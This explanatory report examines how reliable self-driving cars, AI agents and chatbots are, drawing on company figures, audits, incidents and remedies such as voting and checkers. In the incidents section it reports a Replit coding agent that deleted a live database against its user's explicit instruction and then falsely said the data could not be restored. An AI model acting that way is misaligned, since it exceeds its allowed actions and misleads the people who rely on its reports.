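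The failure looked the same as before, but this time a person had supplied the wrong answer. Fixing one cause of a failure does not show that the failure has stopped. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the regulator opened a new inquiry in November 2026 because most of the known violations happened after the fix. Waymo said it had received no citations since March.

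Waymo's cars also had trouble with construction zones on freeways. Six months after opening freeway rides to passengers, Waymo paused them in four metropolitan areas to improve how its cars handled these zones, as ABC7 News' *Waymo pauses freeway rides to improve response in construction zones* (2026) reported. Waymo then issued a recall after cars had driven past ramp-closure signs, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. The problem recurred on 5 November 2026, when a car entered a construction zone, and the next day another tried to overtake highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic, SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* reports.

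California's DMV then barred Waymo from running driverless cars on freeways, calling the operation an "imminent hazard" (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026). Waymo stopped freeway service nationwide, issued another recall, and was still working on a remedy on 20 November (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*). Nobody had reported a collision or injury from the closed-lane incidents, so a freeway crash rate would have given no warning of them, even if Waymo had published one. Rides on city streets continued because the company could remove freeways from the operating domain without shutting down everything else.

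### Tesla's cameras

Tesla is trying to reach the same goal with cameras alone. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, argues that people drive by sight and that readings from additional sensors can conflict. Cameras are also cheap enough to put in every car Tesla sells, so the company can collect data on rare situations from millions of customers, and it hopes to avoid mapping each city in detail. Waymo argues that lidar and radar measure distance directly and can compensate for a camera's mistakes. That approach costs more, and Waymo's Jaguars retail from $57,000, according to GSMinfo.

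Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, nine years after its staged self-driving video, with an employee in each car ready to intervene. *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows* reports nine crashes in roughly 500,000 miles between July and November, or one per 55,000 miles. Human drivers have about one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles, but the comparison is unfair because companies must report much smaller incidents. IIHS estimated that 22% of crashes involving earlier driverless and supervised test cars were serious enough for a police report. At that share, Tesla would have had about two such crashes, or one per 250,000 miles. The share may be higher now, since a 2025 rule change removed many trivial incidents from the reports. Two crashes are also too few to establish a rate, and the employees may have prevented others.

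Some crashes also had little to do with the driving software. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes two that happened while a remote operator was driving. In one of them, the car hit a metal fence.

Tesla's Cybercab, a purpose-built robotaxi, entered service in autumn 2026. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, counts eight crashes in about two months. According to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, four happened in driverless service at no more than about 5 miles an hour, and the two with reported injuries happened at higher speeds in tests with a driver aboard. Without the mileage, the count doesn't show whether Cybercabs crash more or less often than human drivers.

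Tesla also advertises that Full Self-Driving, the system it sells to customers, has nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, disputes Tesla's methods and argues that crashes have recently grown faster than miles. Part of that growth could come from a shift towards city driving, which rose from 36% to 42% of miles in about a year. Neither side's figures show whether the software could drive alone, because customers have to supervise it and take over when it errs.

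Waymo has much better evidence of safety than Tesla. This doesn't prove that cameras alone are inadequate, because the companies also differ in their maps, use of remote operators and years of driverless service. A fair test would compare otherwise similar cars with and without lidar on the same roads.

### What carries over to language models

The 11 years between the start of Google's project and its public driverless service are a poor guide to how long software agents will take to become reliable. Car developers had to build vehicles, survey streets and get permits, and they couldn't let early versions fail in public use. A company can release an agent to millions of users in a day and see its common failures almost immediately. Karpathy's march of nines could go much faster for agents, although a faulty update would also reach all users at once.

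Many agents can also be useful at success rates that would be intolerable in a car, because they can check or undo their work, whereas a car has a fraction of a second to act and can't undo a collision. The history of self-driving cars is a better guide to agents that take irreversible actions.

Reliability is harder to measure for agents than for self-driving cars. Waymo could compare its cars with human drivers because governments had spent decades recording crashes and estimating miles driven. Few kinds of office work have a comparable record of how often employees make mistakes or how serious those mistakes are. Agents also do many kinds of work, so an average across all of them would hide more variation than a crash rate does.

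Limiting the operating domain can work for both self-driving cars and AI agents, but the limits are easier to define for a car. Software can check a car's position against the edge of a map. An operator can restrict which tools an agent uses and which accounts it can access, but requests come in ordinary language, and an unusual one can look routine. Waymo faced a version of this problem when traffic cones took roads out of its permitted area.

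The school-bus fault is probably the part of the self-driving record most relevant to other machine learning systems. After the service's cars had driven 100 million miles, a change to one learned component made an older, unchanged feature behave dangerously. AI agents can fail in the same way, because a new model can respond differently to instructions that worked well with the old one.

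## Generative systems in use: success rates, surveys and incidents

No public record of language models in use is as complete as Waymo's crash record. Anyone estimating how often these systems fail has to combine companies' own logs, outside tests, user surveys and news reports of individual failures.

### Agents at work inside OpenAI and Google

In November 2026 OpenAI estimated how often its coding agents finish its researchers' tasks without help. The success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The rate on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35% over the same period.

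These averages combine kinds of work with very different results. The table shows the figures OpenAI highlighted and two more from iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian summary.

| Kind of work | Unaided success |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
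| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | 25% |

Success rates differed less between broader categories. Between August and October, they were 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

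OpenAI explained its method in an earlier report in September. An AI agent classified each task by looking for evidence of whether it had succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would have needed. For a June study of its coding agent Codex, OpenAI used a model to make such estimates, according to Virtualization Review (2026). Errors in those estimates can put tasks in the wrong group.

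The September analysis left out tasks whose outcome was unclear, so its success rate could be far off. Suppose the outcome was unclear in a fifth of tasks, and the agents succeeded on 46% of the rest. The true success rate could then be anywhere from 37% to 57%. The classifier can also label bad work as good. TechRadar reports that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take a person considerable effort to correct.

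The September success figures also included tasks in which a person had intervened. OpenAI found that over the preceding six months, researchers had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The company updated its method for the November report, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable.

The trend from March to October is harder to interpret than the level, because researchers choose what to delegate. Suppose half the tasks a team gives its agents are monitoring and half are writing code to run finished models. At the rates in the table, the agents would succeed 52% of the time. With no change in the agents' ability, that rate would rise to 68% if monitoring grew to 80% of the tasks, and fall to 36% if it shrank to 20%. Grouping tasks by length doesn't remove the problem, since both kinds of work can take three hours.

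The bias could go either way. Researchers who learn what agents do well may stop giving them anything else, which would exaggerate the improvement. But people also try harder work as agents get better, which would make the improvement look smaller than it was. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* describes Codex users moving from short interactions to longer and more difficult tasks. OpenAI warned that changes in delegation might explain part of the rise, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). OpenAI could separate the effect of these changes from improvement in the agents by giving each new model the same sample of old tasks.

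OpenAI's researchers evidently find the agents useful despite these failures. In October the median researcher used $2,400 of computing a day on agents, at list prices, and more than two-thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once at busy times. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to help from a mid-career engineer using a 2024 model, Infobae reports. The researchers work for the company that makes the agents and don't pay for the computing themselves, so outside customers might choose differently. They also know the work well enough to spot many of the agents' mistakes.

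People steered or contributed to about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind in September 2026, even though AI wrote more than 75% of the production code. Agents handled 11.9% of changes entirely, up from 7.5% in April, according to iXBT's *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026), which summarises Google's safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model.

The 88% figure is good evidence of how Google's engineers work with agents, but weak evidence of what the agents would do alone. An engineer might step in because the agent has made a mistake, or because they prefer to design the change and let the agent type it, so the figure is not a failure rate. The other 12% is not unattended automation either, because a person reviews every change before release.

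### Ramez Naam's case against the forecasts

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses these companies' data to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do at work. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools.

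For comparison, Naam estimates METR's time horizons for the same companies' models from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Among the models METR has tested, the 80% horizon doubled with each gain of about five points on the index. The estimated benchmark horizon is roughly six hours for Google, 41 times as long as the real one, and roughly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times as long. The original *AI 2027* scenario, a 2025 forecast of very fast progress, overshoots by a factor of more than 100. Naam also finds that OpenAI's real 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than either forecast implied.

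The two success rates that OpenAI published for each month provide a rough check. The table shows the result of drawing METR's curve through them, with each group of tasks placed at the geometric mean of its range's endpoints (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours).

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min |
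| Implied 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min |

The 50% horizon more than doubled in seven months, a rate of one doubling every five months, which is fairly close to the 3.6 months METR measured on its own tasks. The 80% horizon barely changed, in line with Naam's argument. But it is extrapolated well beyond the two data points, so a small error in them changes it a lot. If success on the longer tasks in October was really 33%, the implied 80% horizon would be 24 minutes instead of 16.

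The 50% and 80% horizons moved apart because in October success fell only slightly as tasks got longer. That would be expected if the kind of work matters more than its length. An agent that can monitor a training run for hours but often fails at a short piece of server code will have a fairly long 50% horizon and a very short 80% horizon.

The gaps Naam finds between the METR benchmark and agents' performance at work may partly reflect how METR measures task length. METR times skilled people who are new to a project, and an expert who knows the project can be up to ten times faster, according to an estimate Naam cites. A task that METR rates at ten hours might therefore take an OpenAI researcher one hour. Naam says his gaps are larger than tenfold. Even if the full factor of ten applies, agents at work still fall short of the benchmark by a factor of three or four.

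METR's human times are uncertain as well. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for failed human attempts and tasks that few or no people had completed. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Combined with the tenfold difference in familiarity, an error that size could account for most of Naam's gap, but only if both worked in his opponents' favour. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the speed of progress on METR's tasks is much better established than any one horizon.

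The tasks and the scoring differ too. A program can score all the tasks in METR's original study. METR acknowledges, in a list of limitations that Witkin quotes, that this makes the tasks less open-ended and reduces the need for judgment. Lee points out that at work, goals can change halfway through a task, and people may disagree about whether someone did it well. An agent that writes exactly what a researcher asked for may still fail if the researcher wanted something else.

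These replies don't justify a forecast that treats METR's horizons as the length of job a company can hand over. Naam acknowledges that *AI 2027* used METR's scale and predicted a gap between benchmark times and real ones, so the dispute is partly about the size of that gap. His comparison also relies on horizons inferred from an index, because METR had not measured those models directly at lengths where its tasks give precise results.

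Research with no agreed right answer is harder still. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, researchers gave agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The people who wrote those papers then reviewed the agents' two submissions and rejected both.

The agents had proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but abandoned them after trying them on poor or artificial data. Automated reviews raised many of the objections that the experts made later, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents stopped with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. Two papers are far too few to estimate a success rate. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the work, and may have preferred their own approach. The researchers, some of whom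 are known sceptics of explosive AI progress, call the findings tentative. An automatic score could easily miss this kind of failure, because each agent did finish a paper.

### Audits of public chatbots

Company logs cover expert users who can correct an agent. Most people who ask a chatbot a question can't judge the answer so easily, and the companies don't publish how often those answers are wrong. Outsiders can estimate this by asking a fixed set of questions and checking the replies.

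The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven chatbots before the US midterm elections of November 2026. In October, 14% of their answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, NPR reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers*. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. If all seven chatbots answered the same number of questions, the other four must have averaged about 7%, so the overall rate is a poor estimate for any one of them.

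Anthropic objected that part of the test used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the website. To find out what voters see, an auditor should test the product voters use, including the software around the model. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's election answers.

Correcting the answer later can't undo the harm from some of these errors. A voter who is given the wrong closing time, for example, may not find out until the polling place has closed.

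The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC ran a larger audit of answers about the news, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Sourcing faults, such as missing or misleading references, were the most common and affected 31% of answers. Major accuracy problems affected 20%. The 45% figure is often quoted as an error rate, but it includes the sourcing faults.

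Gemini did much worse than the other three assistants, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of its sourcing. The four assistants declined to answer only about 0.5% of questions, although a system's information about news is often incomplete or a few days old.

The broadcasters collected the answers in mid-2025, so the percentages don't describe the assistants of late 2026. They also chose the questions and set the standard for a "significant" problem, and as news publishers they have an interest in how AI companies use and credit their work. But journalists, who graded the answers, can recognise a distorted quotation that an automatic check would miss.

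The 14% and the 45% can't be compared, because the first counts wrong or outdated facts about voting and the second counts any serious fault in a news answer, including a bad link. Neither is the error rate of an average conversation, because the auditors decided how often each topic came up. An audit is most useful when the same people repeat the same questions later, because a change in the score is then evidence that the product has changed. Even then, developers may have fixed the answers to those particular questions, so auditors need to keep some of the questions secret.

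### What users say about unreliability

Anthropic used Claude to interview more than 80,000 Claude users about their hopes and fears for AI, and published the results in March 2026. The most common concern was unreliability, which about 27% mentioned, ahead of AI's effect on jobs.

The result shows that errors bother people who use these systems, but it doesn't measure how often errors happen. People only complain about mistakes they notice. A lawyer who checks every citation may find false ones that a less careful colleague would miss. Complaints can also grow as a system improves, if people start to trust it with work where mistakes do more harm. Because Anthropic interviewed its own users, the sample leaves out people who had found AI too unreliable to use.

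Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #161 Part 1* notes that people who have used Claude for longer hand over full control slightly less often and go back and forth with it more carefully. They may have learned where it fails, but they may also have moved on to work that needs more guidance.

### The claim that 95% of AI pilots fail

*The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report by Challapally, Pease and colleagues in the NANDA project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reported that 95% of organisations were getting no return from their spending on generative AI. This is the most widely quoted survey figure about AI in business, but journalists soon changed it to a claim that 95% of AI pilots fail.

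The researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at industry conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects. None of these is a random sample of companies. People who attend a conference about AI may be unusually keen on it or frustrated by it, and companies tend to announce projects when they start rather than when they end.

The 5% refers to AI tools that a company builds or buys for a particular task. About 60% of organisations had looked at such tools, 20% had reached the pilot stage and 5% had put one into production with a lasting effect on productivity or profit. The 95% therefore includes organisations that never ran a pilot. Among those that did, 5 out of 20 succeeded, so the failure rate was 75%.

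Even the 5% figure is imprecise because of the sample. If it comes from the 52 organisations interviewed, it represents two or three companies. With three successes, the 95% confidence interval for the share of organisations that succeed runs from about 1% to 16%, before allowing for any bias in who took part. The report describes its figures as directionally accurate and based on interviews rather than on companies' official accounts.

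The definition of success is also strict. A tool had to move beyond the pilot stage and produce a measurable benefit, and the researchers looked at returns about six months after the pilot. A tool that saved every employee ten minutes a day could fail if nobody measured the time saved or it didn't show up in the accounts. A tool that worked perfectly could also fail if it cost too much.

General-purpose chatbots did far better in the same report. Nearly 40% of organisations said they had deployed one, and many employees used personal accounts for work whether or not their employer had bought a subscription. People can usually check a chatbot's draft before they use it, which may explain part of the difference.

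In *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study*, one critic, Scott Raynovich of the research firm Futuriom, objected to the report's thin data and unclear method. Another objection is that NANDA has an interest in the report's conclusions. It develops infrastructure for networks of AI agents, and the report recommends that companies cross the "divide" by using agents that remember and learn. This is a reason to want the underlying data, though it doesn't make the figures wrong.

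The report contains some evidence about reliability, since its interviewees complained that tools forgot context, didn't learn from corrections and broke down in unusual cases. But it doesn't say how many of the unsuccessful projects ended for those reasons rather than because of cost, poor planning or staff who didn't want the tool, so the 95% figure shouldn't be used as a failure rate for AI systems. It is better evidence that many companies in early 2025 struggled to turn promising trials into measurable results.

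### Three failures that became public

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had told the agent to make no further changes without his permission, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. It then wrote that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried and succeeded.

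The deletion was mainly a failure of severity. The agent also failed on predictability, because its false statement about recovery could have led Lemkin to give up on data he could still save. Its answers about its own mistake were no safer to rely on than its answers about anything else.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began separating the database an agent works on from the one customers use, improved its tools for restoring data, and worked on a mode in which the agent can plan without changing anything. These measures limit the damage from a mistake. Separate databases would have protected Lemkin's live records even if the agent had still ignored his instructions.

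Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. Air Canada didn't give the reduction after travel, and it refused Moffatt the refund. The chatbot's answer had included a link to a page on the airline's website with the correct policy.

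In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The airline had argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal rejected this and found that a customer had no reason to know that one part of the website was accurate and another wasn't.

In safety engineering terms, Air Canada's chatbot failed on predictability, because nothing distinguished its wrong answer from a right one. Before the case, the airline had offered Moffatt a $200 voucher and promised to update the chatbot. By the time the ruling made news, reporters could no longer find the chatbot on the airline's website.

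The ruling doesn't establish that a language model hallucinated the answer, although people often cite the case as an example of this. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and Moffatt used it before the release of ChatGPT. An employee could have written the wrong answer into a conventional program. The case is therefore weak evidence about generative AI, though it strongly supports the view that a company can be liable for what its chatbot tells customers.

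New York City's chatbot for business owners used a language model through Microsoft's cloud service. Reporters from The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, tested it in March 2024. It told them that employers could take a share of their workers' tips and that landlords could refuse tenants who paid with housing vouchers, both of which are illegal in the city.

One reporter got the right answer about vouchers, but ten other staff members then asked the same question and got the wrong one. The chatbot's answers were therefore mostly consistent but wrong, like those of the coding agents in Mehta's experiment that failed the same task five times. A landlord who repeated the question would have been wrongly reassured. The more important failure was again poor predictability, because the chatbot gave illegal advice as confidently as sound advice, on an official city website.

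The city kept the chatbot online and strengthened the notice that its answers might be wrong and weren't legal advice. Mayor Eric Adams defended the chatbot as a pilot that the city would improve. A general warning doesn't help a shopkeeper decide which answers to check, and it defeats much of the purpose of a service for people who don't know the rules. In January 2026 a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, said he planned to shut the chatbot down.

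### Why incidents don't give a failure rate

A published incident shows that a system can fail in a particular way, just as a selected demonstration shows that it can succeed. In both cases, the audience usually doesn't know how many other runs there were.

Suppose the news reports that an agent deleted a database it should have left alone. The known deletion rate is one in 10,000 if people have used the agent for 10,000 tasks, but one in 100 million if they have used it for 100 million. The true number of deletions is also uncertain, because most people who lose data don't tell a reporter. If only one deletion in 100 becomes public, the true rate is 100 times the known rate.

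Whether a failure becomes public also depends on who experiences it and how strange or harmful it is. Lemkin was describing his project day by day to a large audience online when the database was deleted. Moffatt's case became public because Moffatt took a large company to a tribunal over a few hundred dollars, which most customers wouldn't do. Strange and harmful failures attract coverage, so a list of incidents tends to overrepresent them and may miss mundane ones, such as an agent putting a slightly wrong figure in a spreadsheet, even if they happen every day.

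Changes in the number of reported incidents don't show whether systems are becoming more reliable. If reports double in a year while use grows fivefold, the rate of reported failures has fallen by 60%. Reports can also fall while failures increase, if reporters lose interest in chatbots' mistakes. For most language models, outsiders know neither the number of failures nor the number of runs.

One incident can still be enough reason to change a system. Replit could decide to keep agents out of live databases during development without knowing how often agents delete them, because the restriction takes little work and a single deletion can do serious damage. A company deciding whether to pay someone to check every answer needs to know how often the answers are wrong, and has to get that rate from its own logs.

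## Methods that raise reliability, and how well they work

Testing a remedy also provides evidence about why a system fails. If an agent does better when it answers a question three times and takes the majority answer, some of its errors were random. If it makes the same error all three times, its developers have to look for another cause, such as an ambiguous instruction or a gap in what the model can do.

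### Voting

Suppose that each of three answers is right 90% of the time and that their errors are independent. All three are right 72.9% of the time and exactly two are right 24.3% of the time, so the majority is right 97.2% of the time. If the three answers always have the same errors, the majority is right only 90% of the time, and the extra answers cost money without improving accuracy.

Voting can also lower accuracy. On a yes-or-no question that a model gets right 40% of the time, the majority of three answers is right only 35% of the time. Voting also needs answers that a program can compare, which rules out many tasks. For example, two correct fixes for the same bug may have almost no text in common.

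Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), which reports the experiment on jointly failing programs that Butler and Finelli described. Students at two universities, working separately from one specification, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million more inputs and compared the results with those of a program they trusted.

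Six of the 27 versions never failed, and 23 of the 27 succeeded on more than 99.9% of inputs. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 or so expected if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight versions failed. One shared mistake involved three points on a line. The angle at any one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student checked for only one of these values. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that minor differences in how programmers work would do little to prevent shared faults.

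In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI. They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these 48 failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected by chance. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them. Programs written by different agents in different languages often failed on exactly the same inputs.

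Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues took the majority output of every possible trio of programs, and the average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for trios. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the average for trios would have been about 0.3. Much of the gain came from outvoting one program that failed on 10,469 inputs. Without that program, the average for single programs would have been 173.

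Language models share mistakes on factual questions too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. In a larger set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

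Some of that agreement may come from errors in the answer keys. When a key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer are marked as making the same error, and this happens most often with the best models. But bad keys are unlikely to explain a gap this large. Some wrong options are also more plausible than others, which makes models more likely to choose the same one.

Voting among models is less effective when they make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 98.4% of questions were answered correctly by at least one of 15 models, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. On the questions they got wrong, the failing models picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The vote also did worse than the best model because it counted weaker models' answers equally. An operator who knew which models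 had the better record could give their votes more weight or use only the best one.

### A million steps without an error

Voting works much better when errors are scattered at random. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) uses a task where errors are mostly random, the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. A player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

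The researchers asked a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, for one move at a time. Each request contained a strategy for solving the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model had to return the next move and the resulting position, which went into the next request. For each move, the system kept collecting answers until one was three votes ahead of every other.

Suppose the model is right with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, which is the worst case for a vote. The chance that the right answer is first to get k votes ahead is

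1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

The table applies this formula to a model that gets 99.9% of single moves right.

| Lead required (k) | Chance of a wrong move | Chance of completing the puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 1,000 | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

Requiring a lead of one more vote cuts the error rate by a factor of about 1,000, so a puzzle a thousand times longer would need a lead of only four votes.

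The formula fails if some moves are much harder than the rest, so the researchers also tried to remove errors that might recur. The model sometimes wrote far more than usual, and its error rate rose from around one in 1,000 on shorter answers to about one in ten on answers longer than roughly 700 tokens. The researchers discarded any answer that was too long or in the wrong format and asked the model again. This did little to lower the average error rate, but it reduced the number of moves on which the first two answers were both wrong.

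The system completed the puzzle without a mistake in a single run of more than a million decisions. If those decisions count as independent trials, the error rate after voting was probably below three in a million, by the rule of three. One move needed 18 rounds of voting, so the errors weren't perfectly random.

The experiment may also help explain why agents fail on long tasks. The model's error rate per move stayed about the same as Meyerson and colleagues added disks, because no request contained the history of the run. When Sinha and colleagues left earlier mistakes in a model's history, the model made more new mistakes. These results suggest that part of the decline on long tasks comes from what accumulates in the model's input, and that a clean, short input at each step can prevent that part of the decline.

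Few jobs can be split up this way. The researchers supplied the strategy, each step had one right move, and a program could instantly check whether two answers matched. An ordinary program of a few lines also solves the puzzle perfectly. An agent organising a conference gets no list of steps. Its choice of venue depends on the budget, the dates and the speakers, and two good plans won't match word for word.

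A single step that the model usually gets wrong would also ruin the whole task. If the model gives the right answer to that step 40% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 60%, requiring a lead of three votes gives the right answer only a 23% chance of winning. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that they tested whether models can carry out a plan, and they leave making the plan to later work. They report promising early results from a version that splits up multiplications of large numbers by itself.

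### Checkers that accept no wrong answers

A checker is a person, program or model that tests an output before anyone accepts it. A checker is called sound if it never accepts a wrong output. With a sound checker, a system that succeeds on only 10% of attempts can keep trying until an output passes, and it has a 99% chance of getting one within 44 attempts. The failed attempts use time and computing, but none of them reaches the user.

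The clearest case is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's model Claude and released it on 20 November 2026. It was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language for proofs. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* estimates that this is more Lean code than people have ever written. No one could read it all, but a small program called the kernel can check every step against the rules of logic. Within a day, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct.

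The two groups that checked the proof did not need to trust Claude's account of why it worked. Alpöge acknowledged presenting the argument before mastering much of the surrounding mathematics, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). That would have been a reason to doubt an ordinary written proof.

Lean's kernel confirms that a proof establishes its stated theorem, but it doesn't check that the theorem is the one mathematicians care about, so a correct proof of an easier claim would also pass. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that reviewers used two separate tools to compare the statement with Mathlib's existing definition of the Riemann hypothesis and found them identical. Another check showed that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, with no additional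 unproved assumptions.

The kernel is itself software, and Lean has had bugs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. This safeguard again assumes that separately written programs fail independently, and Knight and Leveson's experiment with students is a reason not to rely on it alone. Two of the checkers used on the Riemann proof, con-leche and con-ron, have a stronger safeguard, because each comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept an incorrect argument.

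A sound checker can't make up for missing ability. If Claude had been unable to find a proof, the kernel would have rejected every attempt. Most work also has no equivalent of the definition in Mathlib. Amazon uses Lean to prove security properties of Cedar, its language for rules about who may access what. According to Lean's website, the proofs apply to a model of Cedar, and engineers rely on testing to check whether the production code behaves like the model.

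### Tests and judges that make mistakes

Most checkers let some errors through. Suppose a checker accepts all correct work and a fixed share of wrong work. The share of accepted outputs that are wrong then depends on how often the agent makes errors in the first place.

| Agent's success rate | Accepted outputs that are wrong, if 10% of wrong work passes | If 1% of wrong work passes |
|---|---|---|
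| 90% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 6.3% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 47% | 8% |

Retrying until an attempt passes doesn't improve these figures, because each new attempt has the same chance of being wrong and accepted. On a task that the agent can't do at all, retrying makes it more likely that a wrong attempt will be accepted. If 10% of wrong attempts pass, there is an 88% chance that at least one of 20 will.

The interceptor programs show how easily faults get through a reasonable test. All 27 of the students' programs passed 200 test cases, but 21 later failed, as did 21 of the 48 programs that AI agents wrote. One student's program used the wrong variable in a calculation, a serious mistake that caused only 1,297 failures in a million inputs. A program with that failure rate has a 77% chance of passing 200 random tests. Even the worst of the AI programs, which failed on about 1% of inputs, had a 12% chance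 of passing.

Even a correct checker may not help much if the agent can't use its verdict. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues let their computer-use agents retry failed tasks up to five times, using the benchmark's own grading as the checker. The table shows pass^3 when the agents had no retries, when they learned only that they had failed, and when a simulated user also explained what they had misunderstood.

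| Model | No retries | Retries | Retries with an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.4% | 55.7% | 63.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2% | 66.8% | 70.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 35.7% | 49.6% | 63.4% |

Plain retries raised GPT-5's average success rate only from 57.6% to 64.5%. If its failures had been random and independent, five retries would have raised the rate above 99%. Most of the failures must therefore have had a lasting cause. Providing an explanation helped, which suggests that misread instructions were one such cause. Gains should be smaller in a real product, where there is no answer key for detecting the agent's failures.

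Developers often use a language model as a judge when no program can check an agent's answers, but the judge may make the same mistakes as the agent. Suppose an agent answers 80% of a set of multiple-choice questions correctly. A judge answers 90% correctly and accepts the agent's answer when it matches its own. If the judge's errors are random and independent of the agent's, only about 1% of the accepted answers are wrong. If instead all the judge's errors fall on questions the agent also gets wrong, and the two choose the same wrong answer on 60% of those questions, as Kim's models did on average, about 7% of the accepted answers are wrong.

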